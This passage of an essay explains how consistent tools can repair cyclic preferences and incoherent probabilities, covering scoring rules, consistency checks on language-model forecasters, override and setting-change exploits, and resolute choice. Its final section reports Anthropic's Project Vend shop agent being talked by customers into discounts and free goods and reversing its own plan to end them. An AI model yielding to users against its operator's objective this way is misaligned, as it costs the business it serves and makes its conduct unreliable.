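| Swap | Agent would pay | Least-squares tool would pay | Tool without the weakest preference would pay |
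|---|---|---|---|
| *a* for *b* | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| *b* for *c* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *c* for *a* | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Full circle | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number is the compensation the tool would require. Both tools have a fixed utility function, so neither can lose money in a circle of trades. But they price the swap between *b* and *c* differently. The tool without the weakest preference would let the agent pay $1 to trade *b* for *c*, while the least-squares tool would refuse. The least-squares tool would accept 50 cents to trade *c* back for *b*, which the other tool would refuse.

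### Which repair changes least?

Each repair is the smallest change by some measure. Least squares makes the smallest change when the amounts removed from each step are squared and added. It removes 2 from each of three steps, for a score of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while dropping the weakest preference removes all 6 from one step, for a score of 36. Dropping the weakest preference is the smaller change when measured by the total strength of the preferences that the tool no longer follows. That total is $1, compared with $3 for least squares, which overrules the same preference and also erases the $2 preference for *c* over *b*.

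Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the absolute amounts instead of their squares, which makes the result less sensitive to a single extreme number. In this example, that method doesn't single out one repair, because any repair that takes a total of 6 from the three steps, without adding to any of them, gets the same score. These include both repairs above and one that takes off 3, 2 and 1, which leaves the tool indifferent between all three options.

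A small change in the payments can turn the tie between *b* and *c* into a conflict with the agent's own preference. Suppose the agent would pay only $1.90 to swap *b* for *c*. Least squares then subtracts about 1.97 from each step, which puts *b* slightly above *c*. The tool would refuse to swap *b* for *c* even for free, although the agent would pay $1.90 to do so. Dropping the weakest preference still gives *c* over *b* over *a*.

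The answer also depends on how much weight each preference gets. Tan and colleagues discuss how AI systems could learn what people want, and favour models that treat a decision as better evidence if the person thought about it for longer. Least squares can do something similar by giving some of the squared terms more weight. If the agent has thought hard about *a* and *c*, and that comparison gets double weight, the utilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.2, and *b* is again above *c*.

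With longer lists, the two approaches can rank the options very differently. When the agent has compared every pair, least squares matches a voting method called the Borda count. The approach that drops preferences matches another, Kemeny's rule, if all the preferences are equally strong. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin, which shows that each voting method always ranks the other's first choice above the other's last, but that the rankings can otherwise differ in any way.

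Kemeny's rule is impractical for long lists because the computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Least squares takes little computation, but adding an option can change its ranking of the others. Suppose the original agent also considers *d*, and would pay $1 more to go from *d* to *c* than from *d* to *b*. Least squares then puts *c* above *b*, although nothing about *b* and *c* has changed.

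### When there is little to rank

Least squares also measures how much of the agent's preferences the ranking preserves. In the example, the squares of the three payments add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the squares of the amounts removed add up to 12. By this measure, 12/14, or 86%, of the agent's preferences were circular, and the ranking preserves the other 14%.

Jiang and colleagues use the circular share to measure how far to trust a ranking, and they warn that when it is large, there may be no reasonable ranking to find. They do not assume that cycles are errors, since one person who judges options by several criteria can have cyclic preferences. When the circular share is large, the tool still stops money pumps, but the agent has little reason to think that the tool's choices are the ones the agent wanted.

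In a test on six films from the Netflix data, the circular share was 30% when the researchers used only which film in each pair a viewer had rated higher. The measure can also locate the circularity. The order of *Witness* and *October Sky* depended on how the researchers turned ratings into comparisons. In two loops of three films that included this pair, the average circular amount per step was about four times the difference between the two films' scores. An agent that found a pair like this in its own ranking could trust the rest of the ranking more than the order of those two.

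Finding the cycles is easiest when the agent has compared every pair, because if no loop of three options has a surplus, longer loops have none either. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with exchange rates for seven currencies, where a surplus would let a trader profit by changing money in a circle. They found no surplus. But if the agent has never compared some of the pairs, a loop of six options may have a surplus even when no loop of three does. The agent could then lose money going around the longer loop.

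### Repairing beliefs

A tool that buys standby tickets or insurance also needs probabilities, and the agent's own may not be coherent. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay $1.20 for two bets, one on each outcome, that together return $1.

Lowering both probabilities to 0.5 stops this Dutch book and also makes the agent more accurate, whether or not it rains. One measure of accuracy is squared error, which counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, the original probabilities have a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the repaired ones have 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The figures are the same if it stays dry.

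Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general version of this. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. A rule is proper if forecasters always expect the lowest penalty from stating what they really believe. Squared error is proper: someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Absolute error is not, because the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. For any proper rule that is also continuous, they show that:

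- if a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome;
- if a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The proof is easiest to see with squared error. The agent's two probabilities form the point (0.6, 0.6). The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain, and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The agent's forecast is off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The move to that point is at right angles to the line, so it brings the forecast closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either end falls from 0.50 + 0.02 to 0.50. With more statements, the line becomes a solid with the possible outcomes at its corners, but the argument is the same. Other proper rules need a different measure of distance.

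*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that defining coherence by bets is equivalent to defining it by penalties for inaccuracy. So if a tool's probabilities rule out a Dutch book, no rival forecast is certain to receive a smaller penalty.

Repaired beliefs are not unique either. Any probability of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, with the rest going to no rain, beats the original forecast whether or not it rains. The repair also depends on the scoring rule, because each proper rule has its own measure of distance, as *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes. Suppose the agent gives a statement 0.9 and its denial 0.3. Squared error moves these to 0.80 and 0.20. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, moves them to about 0.82 and 0.18. The second repair always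 lowers the logarithmic penalty, but if the statement is false, it raises the squared error from 1.30 to 1.35.

The guarantee covers only the total penalty, so the penalty for a single statement can rise. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the error on that statement from 0.16 to 0.25. The total falls only because the error on "no rain" drops from 0.36 to 0.25. If the agent's figure for rain came from a good weather service and its figure for no rain was a guess, the repair has made the more reliable figure less accurate.

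### A test that preferences lack

The agent can still check later whether its repaired beliefs were accurate. Suppose one tool usually gives rain a probability of 0.5 and another usually gives it 0.3. Both are coherent, so neither is more accurate in every possible outcome. But after a year of weather, the agent can compare their average penalties under a proper scoring rule and keep the tool that did better. Different proper scoring rules may rank two similar tools differently, but they all give the best expected score to the true probabilities.

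Nothing similar can settle the disagreement about *b* and *c*. Each tool follows its own ranking consistently, and no outcome the agent observes after swapping *b* for *c* will show which ranking was correct. Asking the agent for its preferences only gives the same cycle again. Choosing the repair that changes the least doesn't settle the disagreement either, because which repair that is depends on how change is measured.

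The agent could record how satisfied it was after each choice and fit the ranking to that. But this makes satisfaction the objective and treats the original preferences as evidence about it. That may be sensible, but consistency doesn't require it. Learning more facts helps only with preferences that depend on mistaken beliefs. If the agent prefers *c* to *b* because it wrongly thinks *c* lasts longer, correcting the mistake may remove both the preference and the cycle.

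### Consistency checks on language models

Experiments with language models show how repairs to beliefs work in practice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for probabilities on logically related questions and measured how much a trader could make from the contradictions. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market that adjusts its prices as people trade. The measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If a model gives a statement probability *p* and its denial *q*, this is

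−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

in dollars, for a market of a standard size. It is zero when *p* and *q* add up to one. For the agent that gives rain and no rain 0.6 each, it is about 4 cents. The researchers count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure, which is roughly what a model would allow by giving a statement 0.5 and its denial 0.6.

Paleka and colleagues used ten such consistency checks. In one, the model should give the same probability to a question and a paraphrase of it. In another, a statement should be no more likely than something it implies. The models they tested, which date from 2024, often failed. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. Models with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between average violation and error was 0.62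 for the market questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

If consistency caused the accuracy, enforcing it should make a model more accurate. To test this, the researchers built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that takes a question, generates related ones, and asks the model about all of them. It then returns the original question's price after the ideal trader has moved it. The program can repeat the process on its own output. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

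| Check enforced | Failures on that check | Average violation on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% to 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% to 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% to 6%, 27% to 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% to 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

(The expected-evidence check compares a statement's probability with the average of its probabilities with and without some piece of evidence.)

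The model failed less often on every check that the program enforced, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Enforcing negation made the model less consistent overall. Its failures on a check of statements joined by "and" rose from 20% to 65%, and its forecasts became less accurate. Enforcing expected evidence improved both overall consistency and accuracy, but the researchers regard these runs as preliminary and don't think they clearly show a general benefit.

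The program does not guarantee consistency even on the check it enforces. Suppose a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The program averages the first two and returns about 0.55 for the original question. It averages 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. The two answers still disagree because the program averaged each question with a different paraphrase.

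A tool could avoid this by repairing all its probabilities together, but that becomes expensive as the number of related questions grows. With all ten checks, ArbitrageForecaster calls a language model 49 times per question, or nearly 6 million times (49⁴) if it repeats the process to a depth of four. Paleka and colleagues estimate the cost per question at about 2 cents for a depth of one and $2,500 for a depth of four. This favours narrow tools, which have fewer related questions to reconcile.

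Consistency is also a poor target on its own. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It would be hard to exploit with bets based on those checks, but useless as a forecaster.

Later work has had more success, though not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies Paleka's checks to a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the trader's guaranteed profit was 15% lower overall and 75% lower on the "and" check, but it was 46% higher on negation, perhaps the simplest check.

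In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news search. For each question, they generated its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. They then reconciled the forecasts within each group. One method, projection, moves the forecasts to a nearby consistent set, as in the proof by Predd and colleagues. Another trains a small model to read the reasoning behind all the forecasts in a group and revise them together.

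| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Revision by the trained model | −9.3% | −83% to −90% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Revision by an untrained model | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly, and the untrained model became less accurate. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty over all the forecasts in a group, because Yuan and colleagues observed outcomes only for the original questions.

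The trained model did best because it could use the reasons for the forecasts. Without them, its improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. If one forecast depends on a recent poll and another on an old article, a model that reads the reasoning can keep the first and change the second, while projection uses only the two numbers. Yuan and colleagues lacked the resources to apply their method to large sets of related questions, so this approach also suits a narrow tool best.

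### Going back to the reasons for a preference

Tan and colleagues suggest a way to do something similar for preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and model this in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges the options separately by each value, such as beauty or helpfulness. The person then weighs these judgments against one another to order the options, though the ordering may have gaps where the person cannot compare two of them. Finally, the person chooses by that ordering. Tan and colleagues offer the model as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI systems.

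On this view, a cycle may come from how an agent combines its values, and a repair could start there. Suppose the agent is choosing among three hotels and scores each from 1 to 3 on price, location and quiet.

| Hotel | Price | Location | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *c* | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the agent prefers whichever hotel wins on more criteria, it prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. This is the cycle from the start of the section, although each column is a consistent ranking. Adding up the scores removes the cycle because it gives every hotel a single total. With equal weights, all three hotels tie at 6 points. Counting price double puts *a* first, counting location double puts *b* first, and counting quiet double puts *c* first.

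There are as many possible objectives as before, but the agent may find this question easier to answer. It may have no idea how to repair a circle of payments, yet know that it sleeps badly and that quiet should count double. Its answer can also cover hotels it has never compared, whereas least squares can't score a new hotel until the agent has compared it with at least one of the others.

An agent can supply the tool's objective only if it can weigh the relevant values against one another. Tan and colleagues expect people to do this only within narrow tasks, so they would have AI systems learn a single reward function from people only in those tasks. If they are right, this favors delegation, because a narrow tool needs weights for only one class of choices. Someone might agree that a quiet room is worth $20 a night without knowing what quiet is worth compared with friendship.

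The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. These experiments support the claim that people cannot always weigh their values against each other, but not the claim that they can do so within a single context. The paper's example of the migrant, who cannot weigh freedom against security even for one decision, suggests that the difficulty may remain. The hotel example shows that cycles can also arise in a very narrow choice.

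The agent's willingness to accept a rate of exchange between the values involved seems to be what matters, and a narrow context only makes that willingness more likely. Hotel bookings are a good case for delegation because people already trade money for quiet and can change the weights after a bad night. The migrant has no such rate. A tool given one would rank the two permits and trade them safely, but the ranking would come from whoever chose the number. If the migrant would rather leave the rate unsettled, the memory rule still offers protection.

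## Scope, overruling and resetting the tool

The booking program protects the traveller only while the program receives every relevant offer and keeps the same ranking. The traveller controls both, because it decides when to use the program, whether to overrule it and what goal to give it. It makes these decisions with the same cyclic preferences that made the program necessary.

The examples below use the same program, which values Memphis at $60, New York at $30 and Chicago at $0. The carrier still charges $20 a move. Without the program, the traveller would pay up to $25 for each move it wants: Memphis to Chicago, Chicago to New York, and New York to Memphis.

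### Offers that never reach the program

Suppose the traveller is in Memphis with $600 and buys a ticket to Chicago at a station counter that the program does not monitor. The program then pays $20 to reach New York and another $20 to return to Memphis. The traveller ends up with $540, exactly as it would have without the program.

A consistent tool that covers only part of a cycle can cost its owner more than having no tool. Without a program, the carrier could charge at most $75 a lap, or $25 for each move. But the program will pay almost $30 for each of the two trips back, because each takes the traveller to a city worth $30 more. A carrier that sells the first ticket at the counter for $25 can therefore take nearly $85 a lap.

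The scope rule doesn't have to send every trade to the program. A round trip that loses money must include at least one trade that lowers *v*, because *v* is lower at the end than at the start. If all such trades go to the program, it will refuse them, and the traveller can safely decide the rest. In this example, the trip from Memphis to Chicago is the only move the traveller wants that lowers *v*. But identifying the trades that lower *v* requires calculating it for every offer, so the program must evaluate far more offers than it needs to decide.

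A carrier can also exploit the wording of the rule. The traveller's rule leaves "anything that involves a ticket" to the program. The carrier starts a Chicago travellers' club, which costs $20 to join and gives members a free ride to the clubhouse. Joining involves no ticket, so the traveller decides for itself and joins. The program then pays for the trip home, and the traveller has lost another $60 without breaking its rule.

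A better rule would depend on an offer's effects instead of its description. "Any offer that would leave the traveller in a different city" covers the club, but also a lift to a friend's wedding, which the program would refuse because it gives friendship no value. If the traveller exempts offers that include something else it cares about, the carrier can add a little of that to every trip. Broadening the rule to close such openings gives the program choices that its objective was never meant to cover.

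### Overruling a refusal

Suppose instead that every offer reaches the program, but the traveller can override its decisions. In Memphis, the program refuses the trip to Chicago. The traveller overrides it, pays $20, and then lets the program buy the two trips back to Memphis, so each lap costs $60 again.

The program's advice matches the traveller's own choice on two of the three moves, so it protects the traveller only by rejecting the third. That is also the only decision the traveller wants to overrule, so an agent can follow its tool's advice most of the time and still lose all of the protection.

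Removing the override would stop this, but the traveller would then miss the wedding. A charge for each override could stop it while still letting the traveller attend. Suppose the wedding is worth $200 to the traveller, just being in Chicago is worth $25, and each override costs $30, paid to a third party. The traveller will then override the program for the wedding, but not just to be in Chicago.

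However, the carrier can respond by paying the traveller to go. A free ride and $10 in cash would make the $30 charge worth paying, and the carrier could then earn almost $60 on the way back. The charge has to be at least $85 to prevent this. At that price, the carrier would have to pay the traveller at least $60 to go to Chicago, which is more than it could recover. The traveller would still pay $85 to attend the wedding. The method works here because the traveller's real reasons for overriding are much stronger than the preference that the carrier exploits, and because someone else collects the charge.

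### Paying to change the objective

Even if the scope rule has no gaps and the program has no override, the traveller may be able to change the program's objective. Suppose the program has three settings, one each for Memphis, New York and Chicago. Each setting assigns a value of $60 to its own city and nothing to the other two, so the program will pay $20 to reach that city and then stay there. A technician charges $5 to change the setting.

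The program's setting determines where the traveller will end up, so its preferences among the settings match its preferences among the cities. When the program puts Memphis first, the traveller would rather it put Chicago first. When Chicago is first, the traveller would rather have New York first, and when New York is first, it would rather have Memphis first. Each change costs $25, including the trip, and the traveller is willing to pay that. The traveller starts in Memphis with $600 and the program set to Memphis.

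| New setting | Technician's fee | Trip the program then buys | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago first | $5 | Memphis to Chicago, $20 | $575 |
| New York first | $5 | Chicago to New York, $20 | $550 |
| Memphis first | $5 | New York to Memphis, $20 | $525 |

The traveller is back in Memphis with the original setting and $75 less. It would run out of money after eight laps, compared with ten if it had no program and paid the carrier directly. If the technician sold all three changes before the program could book a trip, the traveller would lose $15 without going anywhere.

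The program has made no mistakes by its own standard. Write *v* with a subscript for the setting: C for Chicago, N for New York and M for Memphis. The three trips satisfy

*v*꜀(Chicago, 575) = 635 > *v*꜀(Memphis, 595) = 595

*v*ₙ(New York, 550) = 610 > *v*ₙ(Chicago, 570) = 570

*v*ₘ(Memphis, 525) = 585 > *v*ₘ(New York, 545) = 545

The proof that a tool stops money pumps joined inequalities like these into a chain. These three can't be joined this way because each uses a different function. The proof therefore guarantees the traveller's protection only while the tool's setting stays the same.

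Foresight does not solve this problem either, because Gustafsson's money pump for agents that look ahead works on the program's settings as well as on cities. If the traveller knows that the technician will offer a free change to New York and then one to Chicago, it will pay $20 beforehand to lock the program on Memphis, a setting it could have kept for free.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited in a different way. Thornley concedes that such an agent may have no reason to resist a change that fills a gap, because its new choices would not go against its old preferences. Suppose a trader persuades the migrant to set its program to value the second country's permit at $100 more than the first, then charges the migrant $90 to swap permits. The trader then gets the migrant to reverse the setting and sells the first permit back for another $90. The migrant has lost $180 because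 it had no objection to either change, though it never wanted either enough to pay for it.

### A guard for the settings

The traveller could add a second program to decide about changes to the first. The second program ranks the Memphis setting above the New York one, and New York above Chicago, so it refuses the technician's first offer.

But the guard also has a ranking, and the traveller has preferences about what it should be. When the traveller is in Memphis, it wants to be in Chicago, so it wants the first program set to Chicago and a guard that will allow this. Suppose a locksmith changes the guard's ranking for $2, and the technician cuts the fee for the first program to $3. With the $20 fare, each step still costs $25, and a lap still costs $75. A third program that guarded the second would have its own ranking too. However many levels there are, the traveller has cyclic preferences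 about the top program's ranking, because that ranking determines all the levels below it and therefore the city.

The simplest solution is to make one level permanent, for instance by building a ranking into a chip that nobody can rewrite. It also helps to allow changes to a level only rarely. The program always loses less than $60 on fares between changes of setting, since no city is worth over $60 more than another. If it accepts only one change a year, the traveller can lose at most about $60 a year in fares, plus the technician's fee.

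Extra levels can also help by making each change more expensive. If the locksmith and technician together charged $10, a step would cost $30 and the traveller would stay where it was. But as with the override charge, the carrier might pay the bill if it could earn the money back on the next trip.

Finally, the traveller's cyclic preferences may not extend to the tool's settings. It might always want to be in another city and still steadily prefer a program that keeps it in Memphis, because it has noticed how much moving around costs. Such a traveller needs no guard on the settings, because its preferences about them are already consistent and the settings determine where it goes.

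### Locks and delays

A traveller that knows it is inconsistent about its settings could lock the program while it has the chance. That stops the pump, but the program then can't respond when circumstances change. Suppose the traveller would otherwise lose $75 a year to the pump. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that its employer will move to Chicago, in which case a program that kept the traveller in Memphis would cost it $1,000. The lock then costs an expected $50 a year, which is less than the pump would take, so it is worth having. If the chance of a move were 10%, the expected cost would be $100, and the traveller would do better to accept the $75 loss.

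In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell recognize this problem with commitments. An agent might hold a mushroom pizza because it hopes to swap it for sausage. The pizza becomes less useful as the time for trading runs out, or if the agent learns there are fewer vegetarians around than it thought. Wentworth and Lorell suggest committing to a policy for responding to such changes, rather than to a fixed set of preferences.

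The traveller's policy could be to put Memphis first unless its employer moves to Chicago. But the exception works like another scope rule, and a carrier could trigger it by forging a letter from the employer. The exception should therefore depend on evidence that traders can't easily fake, such as where the traveller's salary comes from.

A waiting period is a weaker remedy than a lock. If each change of setting takes 30 days, the traveller can make at most 12 changes a year, enough for four laps at a total cost of $300. This slows the pump but does not stop it, because the traveller will still prefer Chicago after 30 days. Waiting helps more with a passing desire, provided the agent can cancel. Someone who wants Chicago only while a salesman is talking will have cancelled by the next morning. The drawback is that an urgent change also takes 30 days, though that is much better than never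 being able to make it.

### Resolute choice

The traveller could also leave the program unlocked and resolve not to change it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it, even if it would later prefer something else. McClennen described this as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

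Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looked for procedures that would make such cooperation work. He was interested in agents that depart from expected utility because they dislike unknown odds, and he shows how this can cost them money even if they look ahead. His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. With $1 in place of his arbitrary small sum, the agent has two options:

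- It can take $1 for certain, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- It can wait for the coin and then choose. After heads, it can have either $100 if the ball is red, or $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black. After tails, the choice is the same with yellow in place of black.

The agent's best plan is to wait, then choose black after heads and yellow after tails. This always pays exactly $1 more than the immediate option. But after heads, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the agent prefers red, whose chance it knows is one third. It foresees that it would choose red and have a one-third chance of $100. The immediate option offers the same chance plus $1, so the agent takes that and gives up the further $1 that its best plan would have earned.

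A resolute agent waits and sticks to the plan. But after heads, it has to choose black when it would rather have red, and its only reason is what it would have chosen after tails, which can no longer happen. Being resolute also makes good plans harder to find, because the agent can't simply work backwards from its last choice, and comparing every complete plan soon takes too much computation.

Jaffray therefore considers how much cooperation is necessary. Under what he calls justifiable choice, the agent rules out only steps that don't belong to any undominated plan. This is enough to stop money pumps. Paying a fee to return to an earlier position is never part of an undominated plan, because the agent could refuse, keep the fee and have the same opportunities. But the agent's steps may each belong to a different undominated plan, so together they can still form a dominated one.

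Full cooperation avoids that, but Jaffray thinks it is unrealistic to expect an agent to follow a plan however unattractive the next step has become. He suggests limiting how much the agent must give up at each step, and accepts that the procedure may then fail. Suppose the agent in the urn example treats the unknown chance of black as 0.2. After heads, choosing black is worth 2 + 0.2 × 100 = $22 to it, and choosing red is worth about $33. If it is willing to give up only $10 to follow its plan, it will choose red, so it has no reason to wait for the coin.

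The traveller would need even more resolve, because it would have to leave the Memphis setting alone every day even though it preferred Chicago each time. Gustafsson points out more generally that an agent with cyclic preferences can use resolute choice to avoid a pump only by acting against a strict preference at some stage. A resolution does have the advantage that the traveller can easily abandon it if the employer moves to Chicago, but nothing stops the traveller from abandoning it for a bad reason.

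A traveller that could keep this resolution might be able to make the same resolution about cities without a program, but the program reduces how often it must be resolute. The carrier may make an offer every day, while the question of the settings may come up only once a year.

### Who has to be consistent already

Whoever chooses the program's setting has to judge a whole series of future trades by one standard. Wentworth and Lorell also separate this planning from the trading. They imagine the agent with gaps in its pizza preferences as two people, John and David, who can each veto any swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both would gladly swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

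Before trading starts, they agree to a lottery. With one probability, John gives up his veto on the first of these swaps, and with another, David gives up his veto on the second. They choose the probabilities so that they will end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. As a result, they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which is a change they both want.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that John and David are strangely inconsistent, because they plan ahead when they make the agreement but consider only the next swap when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes sense if the planner and the trader are different. For example, a designer, evolution or machine learning might set a system's preferences in advance.

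Thornley replied with a dilemma that builds on *There are no coherence theorems*. If an agent can foresee its trades, it can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid any series of trades that is worse than another available series. If it can't foresee them, it may miss a better option, but it won't know that and so has no reason to change its preferences. The argument for filling the gaps therefore applies only when a far-sighted optimizer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley considers this an interesting result, but not the usual claim that advanced agents will see for themselves that they must maximize expected utility.

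He also argues that the optimizer may gain nothing. Suppose a short-sighted migrant must choose between two permits. In one kind of market, a migrant that takes the second permit can later swap it for the first permit plus a bonus. In the other kind, the roles of the permits are reversed. If the two markets are equally likely and the migrant takes the first permit with probability *p*, its chance of missing the bonus is

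0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is. Giving the migrant a fixed preference makes no difference. If the first kind of market has a probability of 0.6, an optimizer can reduce the chance of a miss to 0.4 by making the migrant always take the second permit. To reduce it further, the optimizer has to make the migrant look ahead, and a migrant that looks ahead can avoid the problem without a complete ranking.

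Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is uncertainty about future offers, since an agent may plan carefully and still not know whether anyone will offer it pepperoni. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat the possible offers as a gamble and choose its plan accordingly. If its model of the future leaves out an offer, the agent won't notice the loss, so his original dilemma applies again.

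Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that a short-sighted agent trading in a cycle may have no reason of its own to stop if each trade satisfies it, so the pressure to stop has to come from a selection process or a far-sighted optimizer that penalizes its losses.

Delegation can only extend consistency that the traveller or someone else already has. An employer or developer can supply that consistency by choosing the tool's setting. A traveller that chooses its own setting must be consistent about that one choice, and must count the money it would lose over a whole lap as a reason to choose differently. This is far less demanding than being consistent about cities, food and friends.

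### Investors with an optional optimizer

People who use automated advice often decide for themselves when to use it and whether to follow it. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a portfolio optimizer that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It takes the stocks that a client already owns and up to 15 others, and uses three years of daily prices to calculate which mix has the best expected return for its risk. The client has to authorize the necessary trades, but can place them all with one click, and can still trade without the optimizer. The median user tried it only once.

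The researchers measured three biases in clients' trading before and after the clients first used the optimizer. The disposition effect is a tendency to sell stocks that have gained value more readily than stocks that have lost it. Trend chasing means buying stocks after their prices have risen. The rank effect is a tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio more often than those in between.

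| Measure | Before | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect: share of gains sold minus share of losses sold | 2 percentage points | −0.6 points | −30% |
| Trend chasing: days of rising prices in the five before a purchase | 2.45 | −0.03 | −1.2% |
| Rank effect: selling of the best performers | 22% | −5.7 points | −26% |

Two of the biases became much weaker but did not disappear. Trend chasing changed very little, and selling of the worst performers did not change measurably.

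Clients might have started using the optimizer when they were going to trade differently anyway. To check this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the optimizer. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who were called the same day but did not answer. All three biases again fell more among the users, by 0.8 percentage points for the disposition effect. This rules out many other explanations, but not all, because the users had all agreed to try the optimizer, while the clients who did not answer probably include some who would have refused.

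The results are only indirect evidence about exploitation, because none of the three biases is a preference cycle and the researchers did not measure what anyone else gained from them. The optimizer also provides information, in addition to a consistent rule. It estimates the risk of each combination of stocks, suggests new ones, and shows clients a chart comparing their current portfolio with the proposed one. Some of the improvement may also have come directly from trades the optimizer recommended, even if the clients' own judgement stayed the same. To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers could give some clients only the chart, and others a program that automatically applies a rule they have already chosen.

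The effect on other trading was mixed. After clients first used the optimizer, their monthly trading fees rose by 155 rupees on average, or about 15%. The increase was significant only among clients who already held many different stocks. Their average returns did not improve, though returns did improve for clients who had held few stocks. D'Acunto and colleagues note that letting investors authorize every trade may help those who distrust algorithms accept one, but also leaves room for poor self-control and excessive trading.

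### A shopkeeper that customers could persuade

The customers in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) were looking for ways to exploit an AI agent. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs gave a version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). The model had a clear objective, which was to generate profits from the machine, according to the instructions Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

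The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also turned down easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

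The return of the discount codes was a failure of consistency. Claudius had a fixed objective in its instructions, but in each conversation it was free to act on something else. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to agree to requests because it had been trained to be helpful. Other losses came from missing information. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without doing any research, and Vedomosti adds that the inventory system gave Claudius no way to check what it had paid. A perfectly consistent profit-maximizer could have made the same mistake if it didn't know what the cubes had cost.

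For the second phase, Anthropic let Claudius see the purchase cost of its stock at all times and gave it a better browser for comparing suppliers and a system for tracking customers. Claudius could also create payment links to collect money before ordering goods. Anthropic required it to check prices and delivery dates for new products with its research tools before quoting them, and considers these mandatory checks one of the most effective changes. They led to higher but more realistic prices and longer but more realistic delivery times, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

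Displaying the cost gives Claudius better information. Collecting payment first helps mostly through consistency, because it protects the shop from a customer who doesn't pay even if Claudius learns nothing new about that customer. The compulsory check does both, since it provides information and makes sure Claudius looks at it every time.

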